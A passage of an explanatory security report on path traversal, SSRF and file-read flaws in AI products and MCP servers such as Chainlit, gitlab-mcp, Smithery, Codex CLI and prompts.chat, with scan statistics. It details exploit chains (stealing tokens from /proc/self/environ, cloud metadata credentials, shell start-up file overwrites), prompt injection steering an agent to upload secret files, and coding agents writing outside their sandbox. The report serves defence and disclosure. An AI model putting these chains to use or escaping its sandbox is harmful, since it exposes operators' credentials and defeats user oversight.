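When a later request includes a token, the server recomputes the signature and accepts the identity if the two signatures match. Anyone who has the secret can therefore write a valid token for another user without knowing a password. The attacker also needs that user's identifier, which Zaban and Shani suggest taking from a leaked database or guessing from the company's email addresses.

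Another target, a file of saved prompts and answers, required no credential. Chainlit apps often use LangChain, a library that connects models to other software, and LangChain can save the model's answers on disk for reuse. In that configuration, all users' prompts and answers go into one file in the application's directory. An attacker could copy the file every few minutes to follow other people's conversations. The same problem affects any app that keeps all users' data in one file that the web-facing process can read, such as a SQLite database.

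The browser could also set an element's `url` field. In apps that saved conversations through Chainlit's SQLAlchemy data layer, the server requested whatever address the field contained and put the response in the app's file storage. The attacker could then ask for a link to the stored response. This server-side request forgery could reach internal services and cloud metadata addresses, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22219* (2026).

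An attacker who can read files can often find the names of internal services in environment variables and `/etc/hosts`, then use the SSRF to send requests to those services from inside the network. Zaban and Shani's example, a variable that holds the address of a PostgreSQL database, is weak because this SSRF could send only web requests, which PostgreSQL doesn't answer. An internal web service that requires no login because its developers trusted the network would be a much better target.

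An attacker can also reach the cloud through the metadata service. On Amazon's cloud, a virtual machine can get temporary credentials from this service by sending a request to a fixed internal address. Version 1 answers a plain GET request, which Chainlit could be made to send. Version 2 requires a PUT request to get a session token, and later requests must include that token in a header. Chainlit's SSRF could not send a PUT request or set the header, so this attack worked only if the company still allowed version 1. Cloud credentials in an environment variable would have been exposed with either version.

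The severity scores leave out most of the risk to other services. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22218* (2026) gives the file read a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.1, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-22219* (2026) gives the SSRF 8.3. The scores differ only because the scorers counted serious harm to other systems for the SSRF and none for the file read, even though the file read can return a cloud key. That choice is defensible because the scorers couldn't know what secrets a given installation holds, but a company that ranks its repairs by score could easily rank the file read too low.

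Chainlit 2.9.4 fixed both flaws. Another SSRF remained until version 2.12.0 in August 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45019* (2026). Attackers could exploit it without logging in if the app had Chainlit's MCP feature switched on. They couldn't see the responses but, from version 2.6.4, could choose the request's login headers. Apps on versions 2.6.4 to 2.9.3 with MCP switched on had both this flaw and the file read, so an attacker could have stolen an internal service's credential from a file and then sent it in a header.

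### gitlab-mcp: an open connection and a tool that uploads any file

GitLab is a service for hosting source code, and gitlab-mcp is a popular MCP server for it, written by an outside developer. Its operator gives it a personal access token, a string that lets a program act as the operator on GitLab. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* describes how a stranger on the same network could steal that token:

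1. **Reaching the server.** The project's example Docker configuration made the server's port available on every network interface. Aikido (2025) had already warned in December that the program's default address exposed it to the local network. Version 2.0.21 fixed that default, but the Docker configuration still exposed the port.

2. **Connecting.** In the mode that the configuration used, the server didn't ask callers to log in. It also offered no supported way to add a login, because its feature for checking each caller's token didn't work in that mode.

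3. **Reading a file.** A tool called `upload_markdown` took a path, read the file and attached it to a GitLab project. It accepted any path.

4. **Finding the token.** The token was in the server's environment, so the attacker could upload `/proc/self/environ`.

5. **Collecting it.** The tool returned the attachment's web address, where the attacker could download the file.

By step 2, the attacker could already change the operator's projects without reading any file, because the server offered more than a hundred tools that all ran with the operator's token. The file read gave the attacker the token itself. With it, the attacker could do things on GitLab that none of the server's tools allowed, and could continue after the operator closed the port.

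For the last step, an attacker without an account on that GitLab instance would have needed a public project to upload to, which Pluto Security doesn't mention. According to GitLab's *User file uploads*, anyone with the address can open an attachment in a public project, but attachments in a private project open only for people who can view the project. That requirement probably wasn't much of an obstacle, since the open connection also gave access to tools for managing projects.

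Pluto Security also emphasises that the process ran as root. This let an attacker read files such as `/etc/shadow`, but it made no difference to the token.

Storing the token outside an environment variable may not protect it. According to the server's current documentation, Glama's *GitLab MCP Server*, operators can also pass the token as a command-line argument or keep it in a separate file. Linux exposes a process's arguments in `/proc/self/cmdline`, where the same attack could read them. If the token is in a file, an environment variable gives the file's location, so an attacker would need only one more upload to get the token.

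A tool that uploads any file makes sense when its server runs on the user's own computer, because the files are the user's. Glama's *upload_markdown*, for example, describes its argument simply as the path to the file to upload. GitLab's *GHSA-wm45-qh3g-v83f* (2026) explains what goes wrong when a similar server for Atlassian's products runs somewhere else. The caller still supplies a path as if it referred to their own machine, but the server opens the file at that path on its own disk, so the same code gives away somebody else's files.

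gitlab-mcp had another flaw that leaked the same token without reading a file. An optional setting let each request name the GitLab address that the server should contact. The server checked only that this was a well-formed web address, then sent its request there with the token attached. Chainlit's SSRF was useful for reaching services inside a network. This one was useful for the opposite reason, because the attacker could point it at a machine of their own and wait for the token to arrive.

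Version 2.1.27 fixed both. The server now accepts only approved GitLab addresses, and it will not start on an exposed address without a login token unless the operator explicitly overrides this. The example configuration no longer runs the server as root or opens the port to the network. The release did not change `upload_markdown`.

Pluto Security calls closing the connection the more decisive fix. It blocks unauthorized callers, but a permitted caller's model can still read malicious text. That text could lead the model to call `upload_markdown` with any path the server can open, including the path to the token, and attach the result to a project the attacker can see.

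### Smithery: one directory too high

Smithery is a registry and host for MCP servers. A developer submits a GitHub repository, and Smithery builds it into a Docker image, the package from which a container starts. In June 2025, GitGuardian, a security company specialising in leaked credentials, found that a developer could make this build include files from outside the repository.

A Docker build works from a directory called the build context. The developer's build instructions can copy any file in that directory into the image and can run commands. Smithery let developers choose a directory in their repository as the context, but it didn't check that the directory was inside the repository. GitGuardian set it to `..`, the directory above the repository, which was the home directory of the account that ran the builds.

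This didn't give access to the whole disk. The build account had to be able to read everything in the chosen directory, which also had to contain the build instructions. Those conditions ruled out the root directory, but the parent directory met both. GitGuardian's first build sent out a list of the files there, and its second sent out the contents of one, a Docker settings file.

The file contained a token for the image registry of fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran its customers' servers. Smithery's build machine needed the token to store finished images. But fly.io used the same kind of token for its registry and for controlling machines, and Smithery's had rights to both. It gave access to 3,243 apps, mostly hosted MCP servers but also parts of Smithery's own service.

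GitGuardian used the token to run a harmless command on one hosted machine, and the output showed that the command ran as root. It then recorded a hosted server's incoming network traffic and found a client's key for the Brave search service in a request. GitGuardian doesn't say who owned the server or the key.

Clients sent their keys with their requests, so an attacker who controlled a server could collect the keys as they arrived, even if they weren't stored in any file there. According to GitGuardian, most MCP servers rely on long-lived keys of this kind, so a thief has plenty of time to use them.

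Smithery hosted so many apps that it was a much more attractive target than any one of its customers. GitGuardian compares the case to the 2025 attack on Salesloft, a sales software company, in which attackers stole the tokens that Salesloft held for its customers' accounts. Because Smithery hosted its customers' servers together, one token with too many rights put all of them at risk, though shared hosting isn't a mistake in itself.

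### Only Smithery's flaw is clearly path traversal

Smithery's build was supposed to stay inside the developer's repository, but `..` in a path let it reach files outside. Chainlit and gitlab-mcp did not confine the affected path to a base directory, so both flaws are arbitrary file reads without traversal.

MITRE's record for Chainlit uses that term in its title but classifies the flaw as CWE-22, as Pluto Security does for gitlab-mcp. In Chainlit, the browser had no reason to send a path at all. The user's session files, or some upload folder, arguably formed an implied boundary, but that reading suggests the wrong repair for Chainlit, a containment check that would only limit which paths the browser could send.

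gitlab-mcp did have another flaw with real dot segments. VulnCheck describes how a caller could put them in the ID of a build job, which made the server send its request to a different part of GitLab's programming interface. The path there belonged to a web address, as in the 2024 ChatGPT flaw, and no file was involved. VulnCheck classifies it as CWE-73, external control of a file name or path. So the flaw that opened files without any dot segments has the traversal label, and the flaw that used dot segments without opening any file has the label about file names.

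### Where each chain could have broken

| Chain | What would have stopped the file read | What would have limited the harm from a stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| Chainlit | Discarding any path that came from the browser | Cloud credentials that covered only the app's own storage |
| gitlab-mcp | A login on the connection, or a containment check in the upload tool | A token with few rights on few projects |
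| Smithery | A containment check on the build directory | A token valid only for the image being built |

Chainlit's developers chose the repair in the table. According to Aikido, the new version cleans the element data before the server uses it, so a client can't add file paths or web addresses. Narrower cloud credentials would not have protected the signing secret or the shared cache, whose exposure could harm users even if the attacker had no access to the cloud.

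For gitlab-mcp, requiring a login mattered more than adding a containment check. The check alone would have kept strangers from reading the token, but they could still have used it through the other tools.

Smithery's check would have had to resolve symbolic links first, because the developer controls the repository and could commit a link that leads out of it. Removing the token's rights over machines would have prevented what GitGuardian did next, but perhaps not every serious outcome. The build machine has to upload images, so its token would still need access to the registry. If that access covered every customer's images, a thief might have been able to replace one and wait for Smithery to run it. The table therefore suggests a token for a single image.

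### What the researchers showed, and how long the fixes took

| | Chainlit | gitlab-mcp | Smithery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The file read, and a leak of other users' prompts from the cache | The steps from an open connection to the GitLab token | Commands on a hosted machine, and capture of one client's key |
| Possible, not demonstrated | Forged logins and access to a company's cloud | Theft of a real organisation's code and secrets | The same attack on the other hosted servers |
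| Reported to developers | 23 November 2025 | 8 March 2026 | 13 June 2025 |
| Fixed | 24 December 2025 (31 days) | 22 June 2026 (106 days) | 15 June 2025 (2 days) |
| Made public | 19 January 2026 | Late June 2026 | 15 October 2025 |

The gitlab-mcp dates are for the file read. Pluto Security reported the SSRF on 7 June, and the release that fixed the file read also fixed the SSRF 15 days later.

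Zaban and Shani don't report taking over anyone's cloud in *ChainLeak*, although its subtitle refers to cloud takeover. They confirmed that the two flaws existed in internet-facing applications run by large companies, but don't say what secrets those servers held. The Smithery evidence is stronger because GitGuardian followed the chain on the live service until it had a working credential. Its estimate that thousands of clients' secrets were at risk is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one because the token controlled the machines.

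Nobody has reported attacks using any of these flaws. PointGuard AI's *Chainlit Framework Vulnerabilities Disclosed* reports no confirmed exploitation of the Chainlit flaws when they became public. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, noted in MITRE's records that a proof of concept existed for the file read and recorded no exploitation of the SSRF. It made both notes within two days of publication, so they don't cover later exploitation. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the Smithery flaw, and French (2025) reports the same in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, probably relying on GitGuardian.

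The lack of reported attacks is least reassuring for gitlab-mcp. Pluto Security doesn't say whether anyone looked for attacks, and they would have been hard to spot because the stolen file would have passed through the company's own GitLab like any other attachment.

The times to fix aren't directly comparable either, because Smithery runs its own service and could protect every customer with a single deployment. Chainlit and gitlab-mcp are packages that operators install themselves, so each operator stayed exposed until they upgraded. Chainlit's release notes, as NewReleases reproduces them, mentioned a security fix and "sanitization for custom thread element update". Operators could hardly tell from this that strangers might be able to read the server's files. The CVE record that explained the risk came 26 days later.

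Upgrading also doesn't cancel a secret that someone has already copied. Smithery replaced the exposed fly.io token the day after GitGuardian's report. Operators of the other two products had to replace their own keys and tokens, and anyone who upgraded without reading about the flaws wouldn't have known to do so.

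## How does writing outside a directory lead to running code?

When a flaw lets an attacker write a file, the attacker's code runs only if another program loads that file. Computers automatically load files from many locations, so an attacker who can choose where the file goes can write it to one of those locations.

Suppose the chart service from earlier also accepts uploads:

```python
def save_chart(name, data):
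    with open(BASE + "/" + name, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
```

If the service's own code is in `/srv/app`, an upload named `../app/colours.py` replaces one of its modules. Nothing happens at first, because Python keeps already loaded modules in memory. When the service restarts, Python loads the new `colours.py` and runs the attacker's code with the service's permissions.

Other kinds of file work in the same way:

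| File | What loads it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shell start-up file in a user's home directory | The shell, the program that runs commands typed into a terminal | When the user opens a new terminal |
| Scheduled job | The system's scheduler | At the time the job specifies |
| Application module | The application | Usually at its next start |
| Configuration file | The program it configures | At the next start, or when the program rereads its settings |

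Many programs have a setting that names a command to run or a library to load, so a configuration file can cause code to run even if it contains none itself.

Running code through an arbitrary write is similar to local file inclusion in the strict sense, but the flaw is in how the file gets written rather than how it gets loaded. When an attacker plants PHP code in an access log, the server writes the log as usual, and a flaw makes the application load it. With an arbitrary write, the flaw lets the attacker create or change a file that the shell or scheduler already loads. This can lead to code execution in any language, not only PHP, but the attacker may have to wait for the code to run, whereas file inclusion lets them trigger it with a request.

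### When a write becomes execution

The vulnerable process must have permission to write to the chosen location. A server running as root can change almost any file. A server running under a restricted account usually can't change the system's scheduled jobs, but it may be able to change its own code.

The attacker also needs enough control over the file's contents. If the chart service converted every upload to a PNG image before saving it, the saved file would almost certainly not work as a Python module. A program must then load the file from where the attacker wrote it and treat it as code or as instructions about what to run.

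As with reading files, the attacker gains something only if that program can do things the attacker couldn't already do, for example because it runs outside the sandbox or under another person's account.

In 2024, Ollama, a popular program for running language models, had a path traversal flaw (CVE-2024-37032) that let a malicious model registry choose where the server saved a file. Wiz's *Probllama* describes how researchers used the flaw to run their own code in a Docker installation, where Ollama ran as root. They did this by changing a system file that lists the libraries that every new process loads. Ollama's developers later fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34.

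Researchers often show that they can write a file without going on to run code. *KL-001-2024-006* (2024), an advisory from the security company KoreLogic, reports that Open WebUI saved uploads under whatever file name the request contained. KoreLogic's researchers used dot segments to put a harmless text file in `/tmp`. They suggested that an attacker could instead upload a malicious model file, since a common format for these can run code when opened, or add a key for logging in through SSH, the standard remote login service.

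Writing a file to `/tmp` confirmed the traversal but didn't show that the server could change a file that mattered, because any account can normally write there. Reading `/etc/passwd` is similarly limited as a test, since any account can normally read it. The SSH route would also need an SSH server on the machine, which many containers don't have.

This flaw has two CVE numbers, one from 2024 and another in OSV's *GHSA-9pgh-j74g-qj6m* (2026), which reproduces KoreLogic's original report. KoreLogic says version 0.1.117 fixed the flaw, but OSV lists versions up to 0.1.123 as affected.

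### h2oGPT: a login token as a folder name

h2oGPT, the open-source chat program from the first section, lets other software upload, fetch and delete files through an interface modelled on OpenAI's. Each request carries a login token, called a bearer token, which h2oGPT also used as the name of the caller's folder. Because it didn't check the token first, one containing dot segments led somewhere else (CVE-2026-65700).

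A login check would have incidentally blocked most of these attacks, because the server should reject any token that doesn't match the operator's key, and few operators would choose a key containing `../`. But VulnCheck's *h2oGPT 0.2.1 Path Traversal via OpenAI-compatible Files API* explains that h2oGPT's default key is `EMPTY`, which bypasses authentication. With the default settings, anyone who could contact the server could send any text as a token, and the server would treat it as a folder name.

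VulnCheck says an attacker could run code by writing to a file that the application loads or to a start-up hook, a file that a program runs automatically when it starts. It doesn't name a specific file or describe a test in which code ran. The claim is plausible because the attacker supplies the file's contents and Python has several start-up hooks. But whether the attack works on a given server depends on what h2oGPT's account can write to, and the attacker might have to wait for a restart.

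h2oGPT's developers had archived the project on 26 February 2026, and INCIBE dates the CVE to 23 July. VulnCheck lists no fixed version. Anyone still running h2oGPT would have to repair the code themselves, although setting a key should at least keep strangers out.

### prompts.chat: file names inside an archive

prompts.chat is an open-source project for sharing AI prompts. It also distributes skills, which are packages of instructions and supporting files that an AI agent can load for a particular kind of task. A skill can come as a ZIP archive.

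A ZIP archive stores a name with each file, and the name can include directories, as in `templates/letter.txt`. A program that extracts the archive joins each name to a target folder. If the program doesn't check the names, a name containing `../` can put a file outside that folder. This vulnerability is commonly called Zip Slip (Snyk, *Directory Traversal Affecting prompts.chat package, versions*, 2026).

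Python's own extraction function removes `..` from names, but a developer who writes the loop by hand can easily lose that protection:

```python
import os, zipfile

with zipfile.ZipFile("skill.zip") as z:
    z.extractall("skills/report")             # drops ".." from names

    for name in z.namelist():                 # unsafe: keeps ".."
        path = os.path.join("skills/report", name)
        with open(path, "wb") as f:
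            f.write(z.read(name))
```

prompts.chat didn't validate the file names in skills (CVE-2026-22661). An attack would go like this:

1. The attacker creates a skill in which one file's name leads out of the skill's folder and into the user's home directory.
2. prompts.chat accepts the name, which ends up in the skill's archive.
3. A user downloads the archive and extracts it with a tool that doesn't check names. The tool overwrites the user's shell start-up file.
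4. The user opens a terminal, and the shell runs the attacker's commands with the user's rights.

The last two steps happen on the user's computer, so isolating the prompts.chat server wouldn't have helped. They also require a vulnerable extraction tool, as NVD's description specifies, so a user with a safer tool would not have been harmed. Fixing the server still made sense because prompts.chat can't control which tools people use.

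VulnCheck's *prompts.chat Path Traversal via Skill File Handling* credits Mehmet Ince with finding the flaw and scores it 8.6 (CVSS 4.0). In that score, VulnCheck rates the harm to availability as none, meaning the attacker can't damage or shut anything down. In a note attached to MITRE's *prompts.chat Path Traversal via Skill File Handling* (2026), CISA calls the technical impact "partial". Neither assessment fits well with code execution, since someone who can run commands as the user can also delete the user's files.

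NVD lists versions from before 25 March 2026 as affected. In mid-April, Snyk noted that the fix was in the source code but not yet in a published release of the package. The fix doesn't protect anyone who downloaded a malicious archive earlier and hasn't extracted it yet.

### Codex CLI: a boundary that the model could move

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, and it runs on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically limits the agent to the current workspace and blocks network access by default. OpenAI says this spares users from confirming every low-risk command. Users who rely on it will therefore review fewer commands, so it matters more that the sandbox's boundary is in the right place.

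When the model asks to run a command, it can also choose the working directory in which the command starts. Miggo, a security company, explains that Codex used this directory for a second purpose, to decide where the sandbox would allow writing (CVE-2025-59532). Reduced to its logic, the code changed like this:

```python
# versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0
def run(command, cwd):                      # the model chooses both
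    sandbox = Sandbox(writable=[cwd])
    sandbox.run(command, start_in=cwd)

# version 0.39.0
def run(command, cwd, session_dir):         # the user chose session_dir
    sandbox = Sandbox(writable=[session_dir])
    sandbox.run(command, start_in=cwd)
```

Suppose Ana starts Codex in `/home/ana/shop`, and the model issues a command to run in `/home/ana`. The old version of Codex would make her whole home directory writable for that command, including her shell start-up file, even if the path contained no dot segments or links. The operating system would enforce the boundary correctly, but Codex would have given it the wrong boundary. Anthropic's Git server had a similar problem with `repo_path`, because the model supplied the directory that should have limited its access.

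An attacker could try to cause this through prompt injection. It could also happen without an attack, perhaps when the model runs a neighbouring project's tests, and the user might never notice that the boundary had moved.

According to OpenAI's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), the bug allowed arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission, but it didn't affect the network block. A command in the sandbox still couldn't send Ana's files anywhere, but it could add a line to her shell start-up file. When she next opened a terminal, the shell would run that line outside the sandbox, with her normal network access.

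Bolin (2025), in *codex-linux-sandbox*, described the fix on 18 September 2025 as separating the two directories, and added an automated test to confirm that they stayed separate. OpenAI published its advisory the next day, crediting Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the flaw, which has a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.6. The fixed version canonicalises the boundary and bases it on where the user started the session. Users of the Codex editor extension needed version 0.4.12 to get the fix.

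The advisory classifies the flaw as CWE-20, a broad category for improper input validation. *CVE-2025-59532 PoC*, a test environment from a Carnegie Mellon course on offensive security, calls it path traversal. That fits better, since the model's input let a command write outside the directory it was meant to stay in.

Codex set the boundary in the wrong place, but a correctly placed boundary can also fail. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reproduced sandbox escapes in four coding agents for *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a Pillar Security report. In almost every escape, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later act on.

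### Which cases reached execution?

| Flaw | What researchers publicly demonstrated | What would have to load the attacker's file |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Their own code running on the server | Any new process |
| Open WebUI, upload | A harmless file outside the upload folder | A program that opens model files, or an SSH server |
| Codex CLI | A file outside the workspace | For example, the user's shell |
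| prompts.chat | A proof of concept, which the public records don't describe | The user's shell, after a careless extraction tool has written the file |
| h2oGPT | No test described in the advisory | Python or h2oGPT itself, probably after a restart |

Of these five, only Ollama has a published account of a write leading to running code. Beber also got code to run with Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, by writing through a symbolic link. For Codex CLI, EIP's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in the Exploit Intel database, lists only the file-write test as a public exploit and shows that CISA had recorded no exploitation.

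The missing demonstrations matter least for Codex CLI. It normally runs under the user's own account, which can almost always change that user's shell start-up file, and most developers soon open a new terminal, which runs the file. An h2oGPT server might run in a container where its account can write only to a data folder. An attacker could still read, replace or delete other people's uploads there, but might not find a file to overwrite that any program would run.

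## How common are these flaws?

Nobody has measured what share of AI products have a path traversal flaw. Two large scans of MCP servers in 2026 found many such flaws, but their results don't show how common they are. Path traversal is better documented in software generally. At least one attacker has used such a flaw in AI software against real targets.

### VIPER-MCP: making an agent trigger the flaw

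For *VIPER-MCP*, researchers collected 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories from GitHub. They looked for path traversal, SSRF and command injection, in which input ends up inside a command that the server runs. Their tool works in four stages:

1. It traces the server's code to find tool arguments that can reach a dangerous function, such as one that opens a file, without passing a suitable check on the way.
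2. It works out which MCP tool contains the suspect code. A language model then writes prompts meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value.
3. An agent connected to a running copy of the server receives the prompts, while hooks on the dangerous functions record which values reach them.
4. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a model rewrites the framing of the prompt. If the agent chose the right tool but the value didn't get through, the model rewrites the value and tries again.

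One of the path traversal flaws was in lanhu-mcp, a server that handles project messages. One of its tools takes a web address and uses the project ID in it as part of a file path. The developers expected a number but never checked for one. When the researchers' software first put dot segments in the ID, the agent "corrected" them to an ordinary number. The software took five rounds to find a prompt that worked. That prompt presented the call as a way to diagnose why messages wouldn't load, and the agent displayed the stolen file as part of its diagnosis. A tester who tried only once could easily have concluded that the server was safe.

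The scan found 106 previously unknown flaws, and the researchers counted a flaw only if the attack had an observable effect. They had obtained 67 CVEs by the time they published. The paper doesn't break down all 106 by type, but its appendix lists 66 entries with CVEs. Of these, 34 are command injection, 23 (roughly a third) are path traversal, 8 are SSRF, and one combines SSRF with a path flaw.

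The researchers also compared their tool with two others on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged clean:

| Scanner | How it judges a server | False alarms on clean servers | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Traces the code, then triggers the flaw | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Has agents probe the running server, without guidance from its code | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
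| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Has a model assess tool descriptions and server metadata | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

This comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because the tool had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The paper attributes the tool's ten misses to kinds of flaw it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, so all ten presumably came from the other 63 servers. That would be a miss rate of about 16% on flaws that other people had found. The paper's explanation also suggests that VIPER-MCP missed none of the known path traversal flaws, although the researchers had first made sure that every server in that group would run.

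### MCP-FSD: attacking each tool with and without a sandbox

*My Credentials, Please*, which defined filesystem capability laundering, describes a scanner called MCP-FSD. Huang and colleagues started with 21,097 listings from nine registries. They excluded forks, archived projects, remotely hosted services and servers whose code they couldn't get. Many of the remaining servers wouldn't start, which left 4,806 whose tools they could examine.

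Of these, 787 (16.4%) had tools that handled files even though the server's main purpose was something else. The paper uses this figure only as a rough way to find servers worth a closer look. It is not the share of vulnerable servers, since the count could include a note-taking server that legitimately saves notes to disk.

MCP-FSD then used a language model to look for faulty path handling in the code. It got results for 4,292 servers and flagged 2,818 of them, nearly two-thirds, with 10,304 separate findings. These are only warnings. To confirm a flaw, the researchers planted a fake credential outside the boundary they had inferred for a tool and ran three tests:

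1. **Attack without a sandbox.** The tool's response had to contain the fake credential, which showed that the attack worked.
2. **Normal use inside a sandbox.** An ordinary request had to succeed with the server confined to the inferred boundary. Without this test, a sandbox that blocked everything would have looked like a good one.
3. **The same attack inside the sandbox.** The credential had to be absent from the response, which showed that confining the server stopped the attack.

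The researchers confirmed 150 cases this way. They matched the exact text of the credential in 136 of them and relied on other evidence, such as a file the tool had written, in the other 14.

According to the abstract, disclosure "yielded 13 security advisories", but the body describes 13 reports to developers, with fixes or CVE numbers still pending. The paper discusses two completed CVEs, both in Anthropic's Git server, and Cyata had already reported one of them.

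The spread of errors looks very different in the warnings and in the confirmed cases:

| Error | Share of 10,304 warnings | Share of 150 confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| No check on the path | 36.4% | About 75% (112) |
| A check that an attacker can get past | 61.6% | About 25% (38) |
| Other | 2.0% | |

The paper reports 38 cases in which an attack got past an existing check. Subtracting these from the total leaves 112 tools that apparently had no check to bypass.

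The flawed checks include comparing only the start of a path, filtering out forbidden text, and mishandling symbolic links. They also include a category for web addresses, where some findings don't expose local files. One repository can produce many warnings, which gives its particular mistake more weight. The confirmed cases are therefore the better guide, though there are far fewer of them. They suggest that developers forget the check more often than they get it wrong.

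The disclosed flaws in earlier sections give the opposite impression, because many of the affected products had a check that failed. This may partly reflect what researchers choose to report. A broken check is more interesting to write about than a missing one. Huang and colleagues also gave priority to cases where an attack defeated an existing control or the project had publicly promised a narrow scope, since those have a clear fix.

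### Why neither scan gives a rate

VIPER-MCP found at most 0.27 path traversal flaws per 100 servers, assuming all 106 of its flaws were of that type. MCP-FSD confirmed 150 cases among the 4,292 servers with analysis results, or 3.5 per 100. The second rate is about 13 times the first, probably more because the methods differ than because the servers do.

The two numbers measure different things. VIPER-MCP reports 106 individual flaws of three kinds. MCP-FSD reports 150 combinations of a tool and a sandbox policy, so one server with several faulty tools could account for several of the 150.

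Both teams also tested only some of the servers they collected, and the untested ones could still be vulnerable. MCP-FSD selected tools that seemed likely to return a file's contents and could run on the researchers' machine. It didn't systematically look for tools that write or delete files in the wrong place. VIPER-MCP couldn't properly test servers that depended on outside services.

The count also depends on how the scanner searches and which models it uses, even when the servers are the same. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers, but only 77 when it couldn't use feedback to choose which prompts to develop. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the number ranged from 0 to 88 depending on the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered almost nothing when it had to plan the attacks, because it refused to write them.

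Neither scan covers closed products, so neither could have found a flaw like the one in ChatGPT's download endpoint. Open-source repositories also include abandoned experiments that nobody runs. The rate of flaws in GitHub repositories could therefore be much higher or lower than the rate in servers that people use.

Finally, neither study measures how often an ordinary agent would make the harmful call, because VIPER-MCP induces the call and MCP-FSD assumes it. This gap matters more for estimating how many users would be harmed than for deciding whether the server's code is faulty.

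### One mistake copied across GitHub

Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, took a narrower approach. They searched GitHub for a single faulty way of writing a file server in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. Reduced to its logic, it looks like this:

```js
http.createServer((request, response) => {
  const name = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
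  const file = path.join(process.cwd(), name);  // resolves ".." but checks nothing
  fs.readFile(file, (error, data) => response.end(data));
});
```

As in Microsoft's NLWeb, the containment check is missing.

A keyword search found 40,546 projects, and an analysis tool flagged 8,397 files in them as possibly vulnerable. The researchers tried to run each flagged program in a container with a file of random text in its root directory. They confirmed the flaw in 1,756 projects, counting a project only if its server returned that text.

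This figure isn't a rate either, because the researchers searched for projects that already resembled the faulty code. It is also an undercount, because nearly half of the flagged programs wouldn't start automatically. When the researchers ran the 30 most popular of these by hand, 9 were vulnerable.

The oldest copy found was a code snippet posted in 2010. Developers warned in the comments in 2012, 2014 and 2018 that it was unsafe, but others tested it and insisted that it was fine. These testers probably used a browser or a common command-line program, both of which collapse dot segments before sending a request. The code then spread through programming courses and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, where one page containing it had more than 758,000 views.

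The researchers sent full details or a patch to 464 projects, but only 63 fixed the flaw. The rate was higher among very popular projects, where 13 of 31 fixed it. Some other maintainers replied that they used the code only for testing or no longer maintained it, so the 1,756 projects don't represent 1,756 exposed servers.

### Do language models write the same mistake?

Akhoundali and colleagues suspected that chatbots had learned the faulty code from all these copies. They asked several chatbots for a file server that used no outside libraries, collected 80 programs for each kind of request, and attacked them:

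| Request | Vulnerable programs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 |
| Now make that server secure | 42 |
| Write a secure file server | 56 |

The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and early versions of Microsoft's Copilot, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current models. The ban on outside libraries also made the task harder, because many web frameworks include a safe function for serving files. The experiment doesn't show where the mistake came from. A model could have learned it from GitHub or the tutorials, and joining two paths is an obvious thing to write anyway.

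More recent results are better for path traversal. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested model-written code for 25 kinds of flaw, first with a plain prompt and then with prompts that stressed usability. With the plain prompt, 91.7% of the programs in its path traversal results were correct, but none were correct for some other kinds of flaw, including one involving unsafe text in logs.

When the prompts stressed usability, most of that advantage disappeared. The share of correct programs fell to 0% under two kinds of pressure and 25% under a third. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 12 programs, 11 of which were correct at first. If the sample was that small, the percentages are imprecise, but a drop from 11 correct programs to none is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that a model able to write the check can still leave it out when the prompt stresses a competing goal.

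*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) gives an example of how small the difference can be. Asked for code that returns an image by name, Google's Gemini and IBM's watsonx used different functions from Flask, a Python web framework. In simplified form:

```python
return send_file(f"images/{name}")          # Gemini: flagged as path traversal
return send_from_directory("images", name)  # watsonx: not flagged
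```

`send_from_directory` checks that the requested file is inside the given directory, but `send_file` relies on the program to give it a safe path. Even so, a line flagged by code analysis isn't necessarily exploitable. By default, Flask doesn't allow a slash in a name taken from the URL path. The flagged line would be much more dangerous if `name` came from the query string, where slashes are allowed.

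This experiment compared two answers to one prompt, so it can't show which company's models are safer. None of these experiments measures how often the agents that now write whole applications introduce path traversal.

### Where path traversal ranks

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks path traversal sixth, down from fifth the year before. MITRE published the list in December 2025 and had announced no successor by the end of October 2026 (*News & Events*, 2026). File inclusion in the strict sense (CWE-98) falls just outside the top 25 (*2025 "On the Cusp"*, 2025).

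The ranking draws on 39,080 CVEs across all kinds of software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). It shows that path traversal remains a leading problem, but it doesn't separate out AI products. It also excludes flaws that never received a CVE, such as the one in NLWeb.

Ten of the path traversal CVEs behind the 2025 ranking are in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which also puts path traversal sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025). Command injection is first with 20. CWE-98 (PHP file inclusion) has none, so path traversal is the more pressing concern of the two.

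### MONAI Label: a path flaw that attackers used

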